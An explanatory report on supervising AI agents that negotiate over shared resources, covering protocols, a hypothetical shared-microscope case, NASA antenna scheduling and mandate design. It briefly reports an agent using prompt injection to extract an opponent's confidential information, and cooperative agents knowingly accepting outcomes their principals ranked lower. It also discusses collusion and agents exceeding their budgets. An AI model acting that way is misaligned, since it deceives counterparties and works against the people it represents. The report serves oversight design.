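# Human oversight of software agents that negotiate for shared resources

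## What these systems are and what the supervisor has to do

A negotiating software agent is a program that makes offers and reaches agreements on someone's behalf. People and firms use such agents to book meetings, renew software contracts, settle freight rates and divide time on shared machines. Human oversight means setting the agents' limits, watching what they agree to and stepping in when an agreement is wrong. Speed is a large part of the difficulty. Two agents can trade offers and close a deal in seconds, before anyone has read the exchange, and the deal may still bind the people they represent.

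### The basic terms

An *agent* here is software that makes offers and agreements on someone's behalf. Today it is usually a language model with tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a repeating loop in which the model plans a step, and the software around it carries the step out and feeds back the result. One example is Clara, an email assistant described in Resident's *The 9 Best AI Scheduling Assistants in 2026, by Job* (2026). When a user copies Clara into a thread, it suggests times, answers whoever replies and books the meeting. Some definitions are much wider. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which joins four British regulators, counts recommender systems as agents in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). A recommender can mislead people, but it cannot promise anything in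 their name. Negotiation is a separate problem because negotiating software can make such promises.

The *principal* is the person, group or site that an agent represents and can bind. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a study of agents' loyalty, uses the example of a used-car sale. The principal is whoever sends the agent to haggle over the car, and the other party (the counterparty) never sees the principal's private instructions.

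A *supervisor* is a person whose job is to watch the agents and who can intervene. The car's owner may be both the principal and the only supervisor. An office manager who checks the invitations that a director's scheduling software sends, and cancels the bad ones, is a supervisor but not a principal.

A *shared resource* is something that several principals want and cannot all have in full, such as a holiday flat that two families want for the same week. A *shared activity* needs several parties to do agreed tasks at agreed times. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed protocol for agents with different principals, gives the example of three relatives' agents planning a five-day family trip, with one agent pressing for a campsite and another for a boutique hotel.

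A *commitment* is a promise by one party to another to bring something about, often once a condition is met. For example, the commitment "I will hold the car until Friday if you pay a deposit today" lapses if no deposit arrives.

### Who is bargaining with whom

In the simplest arrangement, one owner's agents divide a task. OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies often split a big assignment among several agents to finish it sooner, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. These agents still misread one another and pass on errors, but the owner can read every message and has the final say in any dispute.

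Supervision is different when the bargaining agents have different principals. Qian and colleagues imagine two engineers, Alice and Bob, whose coding agents share access to the same files. Alice's agent tries to fix a security bug while Bob's reorganises the code that contains it, and neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. The same New York Times report describes a milder case, a New York dinner where 14 of the guests' agents met in an online chatroom. Dorothy Chang, the investor who organised it, could make rules for the room, but the owners still decided their agents' aims. Her rules set a thirty-minute limit and banned links and any information that an agent's owner had not cleared.

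Agents also bargain with people. Reid and colleagues cite the software firm Pactum, whose agents negotiate for Walmart with people at its suppliers, within limits that Walmart sets. HappyRobot's agents settle rates and bookings with freight carriers by phone and email, and they too deal mostly with people.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments differently, by the rules the parties share. Either one organisation governs every agent, several organisations accept a joint framework, or no common authority exists. The two schemes overlap only partly, because agents of different principals may bargain under good joint rules or under none. An "organisation" in their scheme can also be a division or a team, which is sensible because two departments of one company can compete for the same machine as strongly as two companies can.

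Once a second principal joins, through an agent or in person, nobody sees the whole negotiation. Reid and colleagues observe that each organisation keeps its logs and monitoring on its own side and cannot inspect how the other has configured its agent. A supervisor can read the messages that arrive and still not know why the other side refused an offer.

The parties' interests also conflict. Both usually want a deal but differ over who gets what from it, so a message may be a bluff or an attack. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School studied more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, NDTV Profit's account of a Financial Times story, describes one in which an agent tried to get confidential information out of its opponent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the other model will read. The supervisor therefore has to look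 for tricks as well as mistakes, which are the main concern when all the agents have the same owner.

Each supervisor answers for one side, and Qian and colleagues point out that no one has authority over both. A dispute ends when the principals agree, apply a policy they settled beforehand, or accept the same arbiter. An organisation that has made a commitment to another also cannot cancel it alone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of supervision, keeps to a single principal because its analysis of who is responsible would need further work to cover more, although its control scheme could include them.

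Human counterparties cause some more ordinary problems. They call back, forget what they said and change their minds without any log recording it. Reid and colleagues mostly leave out dealings between agents and people, although several of the commercial deployments they list involve them.

### From distributed problem solving to personal agents

The research began around 1980 with work on *distributed problem solving*, in which computer scientists spread one problem over several computers, none of which held enough information to solve it alone. In the 1980 Contract Net protocol, for example, one machine announced a task and others bid for it. All the machines served the same goal, so a lopsided bargain between two of them was not unfair to anyone.

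Researchers began to study negotiation between agents with conflicting interests in the 1990s. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces the main line of this work. In 1994 Rosenschein and Zlotkin classified negotiations by what is at stake: tasks to distribute, a state of the world to bring about, or outcomes that each agent values to a different degree. Four years later Faratin, Sierra and Jennings published formulas that compute an agent's next offer from the approaching deadline and the opponent's behaviour, and in 2001 Kraus presented a strategic model of bargaining under time pressure.

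Meeting scheduling was an obvious place to try such ideas because the calendars were already on computers. Starting in 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California let agents called Electric Elves reschedule its own members' meetings. Since 2010, researchers have pitted their programs against each other in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) mentions a pilot in which agents negotiated with humans.

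Most of these programs exchanged offers in a fixed format and could deal only with software built for it. Language models removed that restriction, because an agent that writes ordinary English can bargain with anyone who has an email address. It can also make a concession in passing that an offer form would have had no field for. Companies soon had agents trade real goods with each other. In Project Deal, a trial Anthropic ran in December 2025, Claude agents traded on behalf of 69 employees, as Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* describes.

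By late 2026 consumers had such agents on their phones. Meta launched Muse in September, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says it can negotiate on a person's behalf, for example to sell a car or lower a bill. The market research firm Sensor Tower put downloads at about 2.8 million in two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. Muse asks its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. Meta does not say whether these include typing a concession into a seller's chat window, which may be the most important step for a negotiating agent. OpenAI followed with dots, whose users set rules for when the agent acts alone and when it must ask. OpenAI is also testing specialist dots for procurement and contracting inside the company, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*. Some businesses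 do not want such agents on their services. The restaurant-booking platform Resy, for example, has told customers not to use automated agents on it, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*.

Procurement is further along. Vertice (2026), which sells a negotiating agent for software purchases, reports more than 4,000 live negotiations, and its customers can let the agent run from start to finish or review every round. Companies are still working out how much authority to give such software, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). In scheduling, Calendly's assistant Callie now negotiates times over email, as Clara does.

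Language-model agents that bargain with each other for separate principals are rarer. Reid and colleagues found few organisations that connected agents by design, though their snapshot dates from mid-2026, before Muse. In November, Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) presented a demonstration in which a consumer's agent bargained with the agent of a fictional hotel. Older kinds of software have bid against each other for years in electricity markets and in advertising auctions that clear in milliseconds, but those auctions have narrow rules and each bid is a number.

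Negotiating agents may come to form what *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls a *sandbox economy*, a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. Someone may design such an economy on purpose, or it may emerge as people adopt agents. Sandbox economies also differ in *permeability*, the extent to which events inside affect the ordinary economy and the reverse. A fully sealed sandbox would be useless because nobody could get anything out of it, while a very permeable one lets a crash among agents spread to the ordinary economy and harm people. Tomašev and colleagues expect the very permeable kind to emerge by accident unless someone acts. Their evidence is mostly analogy, chiefly with high-frequency trading and the "flash crash" of 2010, so the forecast is open to doubt, but the distinctions of origin and permeability are useful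 without it. They also point out that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

### Three laboratories and one microscope

A hypothetical case illustrates what a supervisor has to do. Three laboratories share an electron microscope that has ten four-hour sessions a week. Lab A's agent asks for five sessions, lab B's for four and lab C's for three. A visiting scientist, who has no agent, negotiates in person for one. The requests total 13 sessions, so three of those sessions must be refused or postponed.

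One obvious settlement is for each lab to give up a session, which leaves A with four, B with three, C with two and the visitor with one. But A then loses a fifth of what it asked for and C loses a third, and C may have a deadline that the other agents have no information about, so the agents still have something to bargain over.

A session is also useless without someone to prepare the sample, an operator to run the instrument, and a computer to process the images afterwards. An imaging run is therefore a shared activity, and each part needs its own commitment. Lab B's agent might offer lab A its Tuesday morning session if lab A releases the operator for two hours on Thursday. The agents propose 120 commitments a day, including those for operator time and processing jobs. Most of these must be small, because there are only ten sessions a week to commit.

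The supervisor is a facility manager who represents none of the labs and can refuse or cancel a booking. Reading all 120 daily proposals would take four hours at two minutes each. Even then, the manager would not know what each lab had told its agent, including the lab's *reserve value*, the worst terms it would accept.

This case includes every arrangement described above. If lab A ran one agent for sessions and another for processing jobs, those two would only be dividing a task. Agents from different labs bargain for different principals, even if all three labs belong to the same university. The visitor is a person, who may be asleep when the agents settle the week's schedule on Sunday night and only find out on Monday morning.

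Tomašev and colleagues would call this a small, deliberately built sandbox. How permeable it is depends partly on what the labs may trade. If they can trade sessions only for other sessions or operator time, a lab that makes a bad bargain loses some microscope time and has to delay its experiments. If they can also pay money, a bad bargain affects the lab's budget too.

### The supervisor's tasks in order

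1. Choose the *negotiation protocol*, the rules that say who may make which offer when and what counts as agreement.
2. See that every agent has a *mandate*, the written limits within which it may bind its principal.
3. Set *approval thresholds*, the size or kind of commitment above which a person must agree first, and name the person whom the agent should ask.
4. Keep an *audit trail*, a stored record from which someone can reconstruct the offers, the commitments and whether the parties fulfilled them.
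5. Audit the commitments against that record, since a promise in the log may have come to nothing at the microscope.
6. Check whether each agent got its principal a good deal, which the mere existence of an agreement does not show.
7. Keep the agents from promising more sessions or operator hours than exist, and from swamping the booking system with requests.
8. Watch for *collusion*, meaning coordination among agents that benefits them or their principals at the expense of others whom the rules protect, and for terms that no person chose.
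9. When something has gone wrong, stop the agents, undo the commitments that the other parties will release, and settle who answers for the rest.

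## Choosing the rules by which the agents negotiate

The facility manager cannot reprogram the labs' agents but can set the rules they bargain under. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) argue in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* that this choice matters most when different people have built the agents. Nobody can then rely on the agents to look after each other's interests, so the rules must make it in each agent's own interest to bargain honestly and reasonably.

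The seminar notes *Protocols for Negotiation in literature* list five criteria that Rosenschein and Zlotkin used to judge protocols in their 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*. A protocol is efficient if the agents never settle for a deal when another would be better for at least one of them and worse for none. It is stable if no agent gains by abandoning the strategy its designer expected it to follow. It is simple if it takes little computing and few messages, distributed if it needs no central decision-maker, and symmetric if it treats the agents alike. The book's analysis leaves out money and assumes that agents ignore future negotiations. Three labs that meet every week will not ignore them, since lab A may give way on Tuesday to gain a favour later.

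### Contract Net

Smith designed the procedure for machines that solve one problem together (*The Contract Net Protocol*, 1980). Suppose lab C's agent has images to process and no free computer. It announces the job to the other agents. *Applications of the Contract Net Framework* (1980) describes two parts of an announcement: a short description that lets each recipient rank the job against others, and a bid specification that sets out what a bid must contain. Each recipient then decides whether it can do the job and at what price (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, lecture slides, 2013). C's agent awards the job to one bidder, which does the work and reports the result.

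The protocol doesn't specify how much an agent should bid. Vidal's *Contract Net Task Allocation* suggests bidding the marginal cost, which is the extra cost of adding the job to the agent's existing work. If A's computer needs five hours for its own queue and seven with C's images added, A bids two hours. If B would need three extra hours, A wins because it can do the job with less extra time.

This works if the bids are honest. Agents with a single owner have no reason to lie, but an agent from another lab might guess that B will bid three hours and bid just under that, or bid for everything and then do only the jobs that benefit it most. Even an honest agent can bid for two jobs before it hears about either, win both and have time for only one. C's agent may also award the job to a friendly lab that made a worse bid. The manager therefore has to compare the award with the losing bids,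 the winner's promises with its capacity, and the final report with the processed images. Some later versions add a penalty for breaking a deal.

### Alternating offers and monotonic concession

In *alternating offers*, one agent proposes a deal, and the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed this kind of bargaining in 1982, and his result depends on how much the agents lose when agreement is delayed.

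Suppose A and B are splitting ten hours of processing time, A makes the first offer, and each round of delay makes any deal worth 10 percent less to both. B will accept whatever is at least as good as refusing and making the next offer. If the agent that makes an offer can keep a share *s*, B could keep *s* one round later, which is worth 0.9*s* now. So A has to offer B 0.9*s*, and the two shares must add up to one:

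*s* + 0.9*s* = 1, so *s* ≈ 0.526

A asks for 5.26 hours and B accepts at once. If B loses 20 percent a round while A still loses 10, the same reasoning gives A about 71 percent. Being in a hurry reduces an agent's share far more than moving second does.

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model that is now old, bargain over a price in this way. The side that made the first offer gained an advantage when each side knew what the item was worth to the other, but no strong advantage when they did not.

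Rubinstein's agents agree immediately because each knows the other's position. Labs keep their reserve values private, so their agents may refuse good offers to seem tough, and the talks may fail. Software agents can also finish a round in a second, so waiting another round loses them almost nothing, which should remove most of the opener's advantage. A limit on the number of rounds changes this, because the other side must accept the last permitted offer or go without a deal. A manager who sets such a limit should draw lots to decide who opens, and should watch for a lab that keeps conceding because its samples are spoiling.

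In *monotonic concession*, both agents make proposals at the same time, and they have a deal if either proposal gives the other side at least what it asked for. Otherwise each agent can improve its offer to the other or stand still, but it can't take back a concession. The talks fail if both stand still in the same round. Rosenschein and Zlotkin named the protocol, though Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, traces the ideas to the 1950s.

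The usual strategy, named after the economist Frederik Zeuthen, is for the agent with proportionally less to lose by giving in to make the next concession. Suppose A asks for eight of the ten hours and B asks for seven. Accepting B's proposal would leave A with three hours, five-eighths less than it asked for. Accepting A's would leave B with two, five-sevenths less. A would lose the smaller proportion, so it concedes. If both follow the strategy, they end up at five hours each.

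To make this calculation, an agent has to know what each deal is worth to the other side, which rival labs may be reluctant to reveal. But if every concession must meet a minimum size, the talks must end, and a program can check from the log that each agent kept its concessions. The check is harder when the agents bargain over sessions instead of hours. A's offer of Monday in place of Tuesday is worthless to B if B's operator is away on Mondays, though it may look like a concession in the log. With three labs, the meaning of a concession is itself unclear, since an offer that helps B may hurt C.

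### Auctions

If the labs have credits to spend, the facility can auction its sessions. In a *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value, and each winner pays an amount equal to the loss its participation causes the other bidders.

Suppose two sessions are on sale. Labs A, B and C each want one and value it at 900, 700 and 500 credits. A and B win. To find A's price, the auctioneer works out what B and C would get without A. They would win both sessions, worth 1,200 credits to them together. With A present, they get only B's 700, so A pays the difference, 500. Similarly, A and C would get 1,400 together without B, but they get only A's 900 with B present, so B also pays 500.

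A's own bid affects whether A wins but not what A pays. If A bids 600 instead of 900, it still wins and still pays 500. If it bids 450, it loses a session worth 400 more to it than the price. C could win only by bidding above 700, and would then pay 700 for a session worth 500 to it. So every lab can safely bid its true value, whatever the others do. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, A would want to bid just over 500, and would lose the session if it underestimated C's bid.

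All this holds only if credits are worth saving. A lab whose credits expire on Friday will bid all of them, however little it values the session. A high bid may also come from a lab with many credits rather than one with an urgent experiment, and the auction cannot distinguish the two. A lab that needs an operator as well as a session must be able to bid for both together, or it may spend credits on one and fail to get the other.

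The labs also have to trust the auctioneer. A facility that keeps the payments could add a false bid of 690 and raise both prices from 500 to 690. Somebody other than the auctioneer should therefore be able to open the sealed bids afterwards and recalculate the prices. The bidders can cheat too, because A and B pay nothing if C agrees not to bid.

### A neutral program with sealed inputs

Many sites prefer not to charge their users. The labs can instead send their needs privately to a neutral program, which works out who gets what. Someone then has to specify what the program should count as a good division.

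One answer is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It takes each party's gain over what that party would get if the talks failed, and chooses the division that makes the product of the gains as large as possible. Suppose an hour of processing is worth 60 credits to A and 40 to B, and neither gets anything without a deal. If A receives *x* of the ten hours, the product is

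60*x* × 40(10 − *x*) = 2,400 × *x*(10 − *x*),

which is largest at *x* = 5. Each lab gets five hours, worth 300 credits to A and 200 to B.

Now suppose A has an outside option, such as a computer elsewhere, that would be worth 120 credits to it if the talks failed. A needs two hours just to match that, so the product becomes

(60*x* − 120) × 40(10 − *x*) = 2,400 × (*x* − 2)(10 − *x*),

which is largest at *x* = 6. A gets six hours and B gets four.

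Without outside options, A gains nothing by exaggerating the value of an hour, because the 60 and the 40 only multiply the whole product and don't change which division makes it largest. A can gain by exaggerating its outside option, since the program gives it seven hours if it claims 240 credits instead of 120. The manager should therefore ask to see the offer from the other computing centre.

The choice of protocol also affects the split. In Rubinstein's alternating offers, an outside option that A can take only by walking out makes no difference if it is worth less than A would get by staying. A expects about 300 credits from the bargain, so its outside option of 120 credits would not help it, and the split would stay close to five hours each. The manager moves about one hour from B to A by choosing the Nash program instead.

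An even split of the computer's ten hours is also worth less in total than giving them all to A, 500 credits compared with 600. If the labs could pay each other, A could take all the hours and pay B 250 credits, and both would be better off.

In *User Preference Optimization for Oversubscribed Scheduling of NASA's Deep Space Network*, Johnston (2019) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposes a program that avoids comparing users. It is designed to schedule time on the antennas through which NASA communicates with distant spacecraft. Each mission may request only a capped amount of time and sorts its requests into fewer than ten levels of preference. The program searches for a conflict-free schedule that satisfies as many high-level requests as it can across all missions, and drops requests that do not fit. A mission that puts every request on the top level gives the program no guidance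 about what to drop, which discourages exaggeration. But the caps depend partly on the missions' own forecasts, so a mission might still gain by inflating its forecasts.

### Free conversation

Language-model agents can also negotiate in conversation, which requires little more than a common language. Conversation is the natural choice when the visiting scientist negotiates by email, or when a good deal includes something that no form has a field for, such as the loan of a sample holder.

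Free-form negotiation guarantees very little. The talks may go round in circles or end without a clear agreement. If B's agent writes "Tuesday should work for us", A's agent may take that as an acceptance while B's takes it as a remark about the calendar. The manager then has to work out whether there is a deal before checking whether it is a good one.

A compromise is to let the agents talk freely but make only a fixed form binding. At the microscope, the two agents could chat and then each submit a form stating the session, the operator hours and what the other lab gets in return. A booking would exist only if the forms matched. A program can compare 120 pairs of forms a day, and the manager would need to read the conversation only after a dispute. Deng and colleagues went further and restricted the messages themselves. Each message had to be an offer, an acceptance, a rejection, a counteroffer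 or an end to the conversation, and the software removed an agent's private notes on strategy before passing its message on.

The rule's weakness is that a lab may rely on a promise made only in the conversation, such as "we'll make it up to you next month", even though such promises are not binding under the rule.

### What no protocol can guarantee

Suppose lab B holds a session that lab A wants to buy. Each lab knows only what the session is worth to it, and neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if both labs act in their own interest, both are free to refuse, and nobody outside adds money, no protocol can guarantee a sale whenever A values the session more than B does.

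Suppose the session is worth 900 credits to A and 700 to B. For both labs to state their true values safely, the VCG rules require A to pay B's stated value, 700, and B to receive A's stated value, 900. Someone has to supply the missing 200, and if the facility will not, each lab has a reason to misstate its value. A may offer 750 while B holds out for 850, and a trade that would have helped both does not happen.

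The theorem rules out a perfect protocol for trades of this kind. It does not apply to the auction of two sessions because the seller is the facility, which has no private value to hide and can keep the payments. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theorem as a conflict between efficiency and honest bargaining. This summary is handy but omits the condition about outside money, which may matter to a site with a budget for subsidies.

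The theorem leaves open how much is lost in practice. Deng and colleagues point to later work on simple rules that always secure a fixed fraction of the possible gains. Their own agents, without knowing each other's values, traded in about 92 percent of the cases, more than related theory allows for fully strategic bargainers. This is consistent with the theorem because a language model does not necessarily exploit every chance to mislead. Agents that push harder for their principals may close fewer deals. In the chip-trading game that Qian, Zhu and colleagues ran, the most successful players were programs written to maximise their own gains. In the simplest version of the game, these programs achieved 74 percent of the best possible total, although a limit of nine turns may explain part of the shortfall.

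The manager should expect some talks to fail even when all the agents are working properly. Requiring the agents to always agree would only push them into bad deals.

### Agreeing on a shared activity

Agents that bargain for the parts of an imaging run one at a time can end up with a session and an operator but no computer. Clement and Barrett (2003), in *Continual Coordination through Shared Activities*, worked on the same problem for spacecraft at JPL. In their method, the agents negotiate over the whole activity. They share a record of its details, such as the start time and duration, and of each agent's role. The record also contains the limits the agents have placed on those details and specifies who may change what.

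In one example, a Mars rover takes 200 seconds to send 25.6 megabits of data to an orbiter. The orbiter may reschedule the transmission or change its speed. The rover may change the amount of data and its priority, but may not reschedule the transmission. It also restricts the start to either of two eight-minute periods. Either agent may cancel the transmission. The rover does not have to disclose what it is doing the rest of the day, which would also suit labs that keep their plans private.

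Clement and Barrett also set two deadlines. Shortly before an activity starts, it enters the *commit window*, in which nobody may change it. During the earlier *consensus window*, bargaining stops and the agents use a quick rule, such as accept or reject. The length of the consensus window depends on how often the agents can communicate. If three agents can talk only in pairs and at different times, the window has to be long enough for a decision to reach all of them.

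The agents negotiating for microscope time could settle everything in a minute, but the visiting scientist reads email once a day, so an offer and a reply may take two days. Counteroffers should therefore stop at least two days before any run that involves the visitor. After that, the visitor should only have to say yes or no.

Clement and Barrett tried the method in a simulation with two rovers and three orbiters. The plans covered three days and contained more than 900 tasks for each rover and 1,300 for each orbiter. Both rovers and one orbiter agreed on how to route their data in a minute and a half. When the researchers made one rover cancel its first day and shift its whole plan, the agents reached a new agreement in less than a minute. The test was small and used simple protocols in which one side usually had the final say over each activity. One orbiter passed the rovers only every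 96 hours, and the researchers used no consensus window for it. The deadlines are the most useful part of the method for a supervisor, and they do not depend on how capable the agents are.

### Bargaining for antennas

For years, people at NASA have used software to help them bargain over antenna time on the Deep Space Network. According to Howell's *NASA expands Deep Space Network with giant new dish in California desert* (2026), the network has large antennas in California, Spain and Australia, and more than 40 spacecraft use it. Johnston reported in 2019 that missions often request 20 to 40 percent more time than the antennas can provide, and that the excess peaked at about 60 percent in one period of 2018.

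NASA's other networks deal with shortages by ranking the missions. The Deep Space Network has never had a ranking because the missions could not agree on one. Johnston also objects that a strict ranking could leave some missions with no time, and that a mission's needs change, for example when it arrives at a planet.

So the missions negotiate. Months before a given week, they enter their requests into JPL's scheduling software, in use since 2011, which removes the conflicts it can without dropping any request. A human scheduler called the Builder of Proposal then cuts and moves activities by hand. This usually leaves 10 to 20 conflicts, which the missions' representatives settle among themselves, in effect by alternating offers that any affected mission can veto. One representative proposes a change, and every mission it affects must accept it or make a counterproposal with reasons. A counterproposal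 can't simply reverse the last proposal.

The veto protects small missions, but it slows the negotiation. *Automating the Request Process for the Deep Space Network* (Johnston, Mason and colleagues, 2025) explains that only one proposal can be open for a given week, so a single representative who does not answer holds up all the others. Each representative typically has to follow about 18 weeks at once.

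Johnston wrote in 2019 that the missions almost never escalate a disagreement, and took this as a sign that they find the schedule fair enough. It may also mean that escalation is more trouble than an hour of antenna time is worth. NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Deep Space Network* (2023) reports that mission managers found the process largely sufficient but were growing frustrated with the labour it required. The auditors recommended looking for something more efficient, such as a priority list. They blamed the complicated process for an odd result after the Artemis I Moon mission launched in 2022, when several small satellites that had run into trouble got priority on the antennas.

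That mission also showed how the bargaining fails under pressure. *Scheduling NASA's Deep Space Network in the Artemis Era* (Johnston, 2025) reports that the network received 17 different working launch dates in the year before launch. As a date approached, schedulers had to prepare one schedule for that date and others in case of delay. The software let a user lock part of the schedule while editing it, so other users had to wait.

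JPL has responded in two ways. For emergencies, a "Real-time Schedule Arbiter" can now change the schedule first and hear appeals from the affected missions afterwards. For routine changes, JPL has built an assistant called DIVA, which in May 2025 was close to accepting some proposals on behalf of schedulers who allow it to. For instance, DIVA would accept a proposal that moves a booking to an equivalent antenna at the same time, or one that moves a booking away and then back again. Human review adds almost nothing in such cases, and waiting for it blocks everybody else.

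The next Moon mission, Artemis II, went better. Ars Technica's *After nearly breaking, NASA's Deep Space Network "worked well" on Artemis II* (2026) quotes a NASA manager on new coordination and scheduling processes that involved all the missions. But Artemis II lasted nine days instead of 25 and carried fewer small satellites, so the new processes may explain only part of the improvement.

JPL researchers have also tried holding some time back. *A Demand Access Paradigm for NASA's Deep Space Network* (Dhamani, Johnston and Lucena, 2021) describes a prototype that reserves blocks of antenna time for a group of spacecraft and assigns each block a few hours beforehand to whichever spacecraft asked first. An earlier simulation with ten missions showed that such a scheme could halve the delay before data reached Earth. The microscope's manager could likewise keep one of the ten sessions free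 until the day before. But the fastest software agent would always win under a first-come, first-served rule, so a lottery among the day's requests would be fairer.

Johnston proposed the neutral program in 2019, but according to the 2025 account, experts still spend days resolving conflicts by hand. Calculating a schedule is easier than getting the missions to accept the caps and trust a program to drop their requests.

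### Which protocol for which situation

In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) wanted to classify situations so that a designer could tell which negotiation mechanism suits each one. The table gives a rough classification of this kind for the situations a facility manager is likely to face.

| Situation | Suitable protocol | What the supervisor checks |
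|---|---|---|
| One lab's own agents share out jobs | Contract Net | Whether the winning bidder had the capacity and did the work |
| Two labs divide hours and keep their reserve values private | Alternating offers | Who opens, who may make the last offer, and who is in a hurry |
| Two parties know what each deal is worth to the other | Monotonic concession | Whether each new offer really gave the other side more |
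| A facility sells scarce sessions for credits that keep their value | VCG auction | The sealed bids, the prices, and any usual bidder who stayed out |
| The same users compete every week and do not pay | Neutral program | The caps, the forecasts behind them, and any claimed outside options |
| A person takes part, or the terms are unusual | Free conversation, with a fixed form for the final agreement | Whether the forms match, and whether they omit any promises |
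| Several parties must act at set times | Any of the above, with a consensus window | Who may change what, and whether everyone agreed before the deadline |
| An urgent request arrives after the schedule is final | A reserved session, or an arbiter who hears appeals afterwards | Whether the request was really urgent |

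## Setting what each agent wants and what it may agree to

An agent can follow every rule of the protocol and still buy the wrong session, or pay far more for the right one than it is worth to the lab. Its principal has to state in the mandate what the agent should try to get and what it may give in return. The facility manager doesn't write the labs' mandates and shouldn't see their private figures, but can refuse to admit an agent if its lab has left a field in the mandate blank.

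### The fields of a mandate

Lab A's mandate for one week might look like this:

| Field | Lab A's entry |
|---|---|
| Goals, most important first | 1. Two sessions before Thursday, for samples that will spoil. 2. Two more sessions at any time. 3. A fifth session, if it is cheap |
| Reserve value | At most 400 credits for each session under goal 1, 200 under goal 2 and 50 under goal 3 |
| Total budget | 1,000 credits, and six operator hours to trade away |
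| Permitted commitments | Buy a session, swap one session for another, lend operator hours. Nothing that takes effect after this week |
| Information to withhold | The reserve values, the credits left, the condition of the samples |
| Expiry | Friday at 18:00 |
| Events that require escalation | No early session secured by noon on Monday; an offer involving anything outside the permitted list; a message that asks for withheld information or tries to give the agent orders |

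If the mandate only required five sessions, the agent might trade a Tuesday for two Fridays and count it as a gain. The ranking prevents that, and the reserve values make one early session worth two later ones.

A reserve value should be based on what the lab would do without a deal. If another facility would sell A an early session for 400 credits, A should not pay 401 here. The total budget needs its own field because A's agent could stay within the reserve value for each session and still overspend by buying all five for 1,250 credits.

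The agent may promise only what is on the list of commitments. A list of prohibitions would always miss something, because a language model can offer anything it can put into words, including co-authorship of a paper. After the expiry date, the agent may not make new promises, but its existing ones still stand. Without an expiry date, the agent might keep paying 400 credits for early sessions after the samples had spoiled. The last field covers kinds of events, and the size of deal that needs a person's approval is a separate choice.

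*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a formal version of such a document for agents that use up computing resources. The contract has seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource budgets, a time limit, success criteria and conditions that end the contract. It has no place for a reserve value or secrets because it was not designed for bargaining. Ye and Tan leave rules about human approval to future work.

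Their success criteria have weights, and the agent succeeds if the weights of the criteria it meets add up to a set threshold. Lab A could give each early session a weight of 0.3, each later one 0.15 and the fifth session 0.1, with a threshold of 0.6. Two early sessions would then count as success, but so would one early session and two later ones, which would let half the samples spoil. If A can't accept that outcome, it has to require both early sessions for success and use weights only for the rest.

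### What a short interview leaves out

Few people will fill in seven fields before they send an agent to trade. Most will explain what they want in a short chat, and Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how well that works. It was a more controlled sequel to the company's *Project Deal*, in which nobody intervened once trading had begun. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. Each then sent an agent onto an open trading floor to pitch, haggle and make deals with the other agents, hoping to get a good summer read.

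The participants also ranked ten books, so that Anthropic could compare each person's ranking with the agent's. The person and the agent agreed on which book ranked higher in 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. An agent that misjudges about two choices in five is a poor one to trust with a budget, even if the result is, as Anthropic considers it, surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

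The agents traded well with what they knew, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. This suggests that a lab with an hour to spare would do well to spend it on the agents' goals and reserve values before their bargaining style.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, adds that agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their own principals had ranked lower, so that every agent could get one. Lab A might approve of this, since it will need B's and C's goodwill next week, but the lab should make that decision itself and write it into the mandate.

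The stakes were low, and colleagues swapping books have little reason to deceive each other, so the bargaining may matter more in other settings. But the scoring method is easy to reuse. A scientist in lab A could rank ten possible weeks on the microscope, then have the agent rank the same weeks using only the mandate. Each difference between the rankings would point to something missing from the mandate, before the lab lost any credits because of it.

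### Agents that break their budgets

A complete mandate only helps if the agent follows it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which a model had estimated. The buyer's instructions were to get the lowest possible price, reject any deal above its budget and reveal the budget only if necessary.

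Nine models played both buyer and seller, against each other and against themselves. The experiment used five budgets for each of 50 products, from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the seller's cost. At the lowest budget, no sensible deal existed, so the right move was to walk away. A negotiation that had not ended after 30 rounds counted as a failure.

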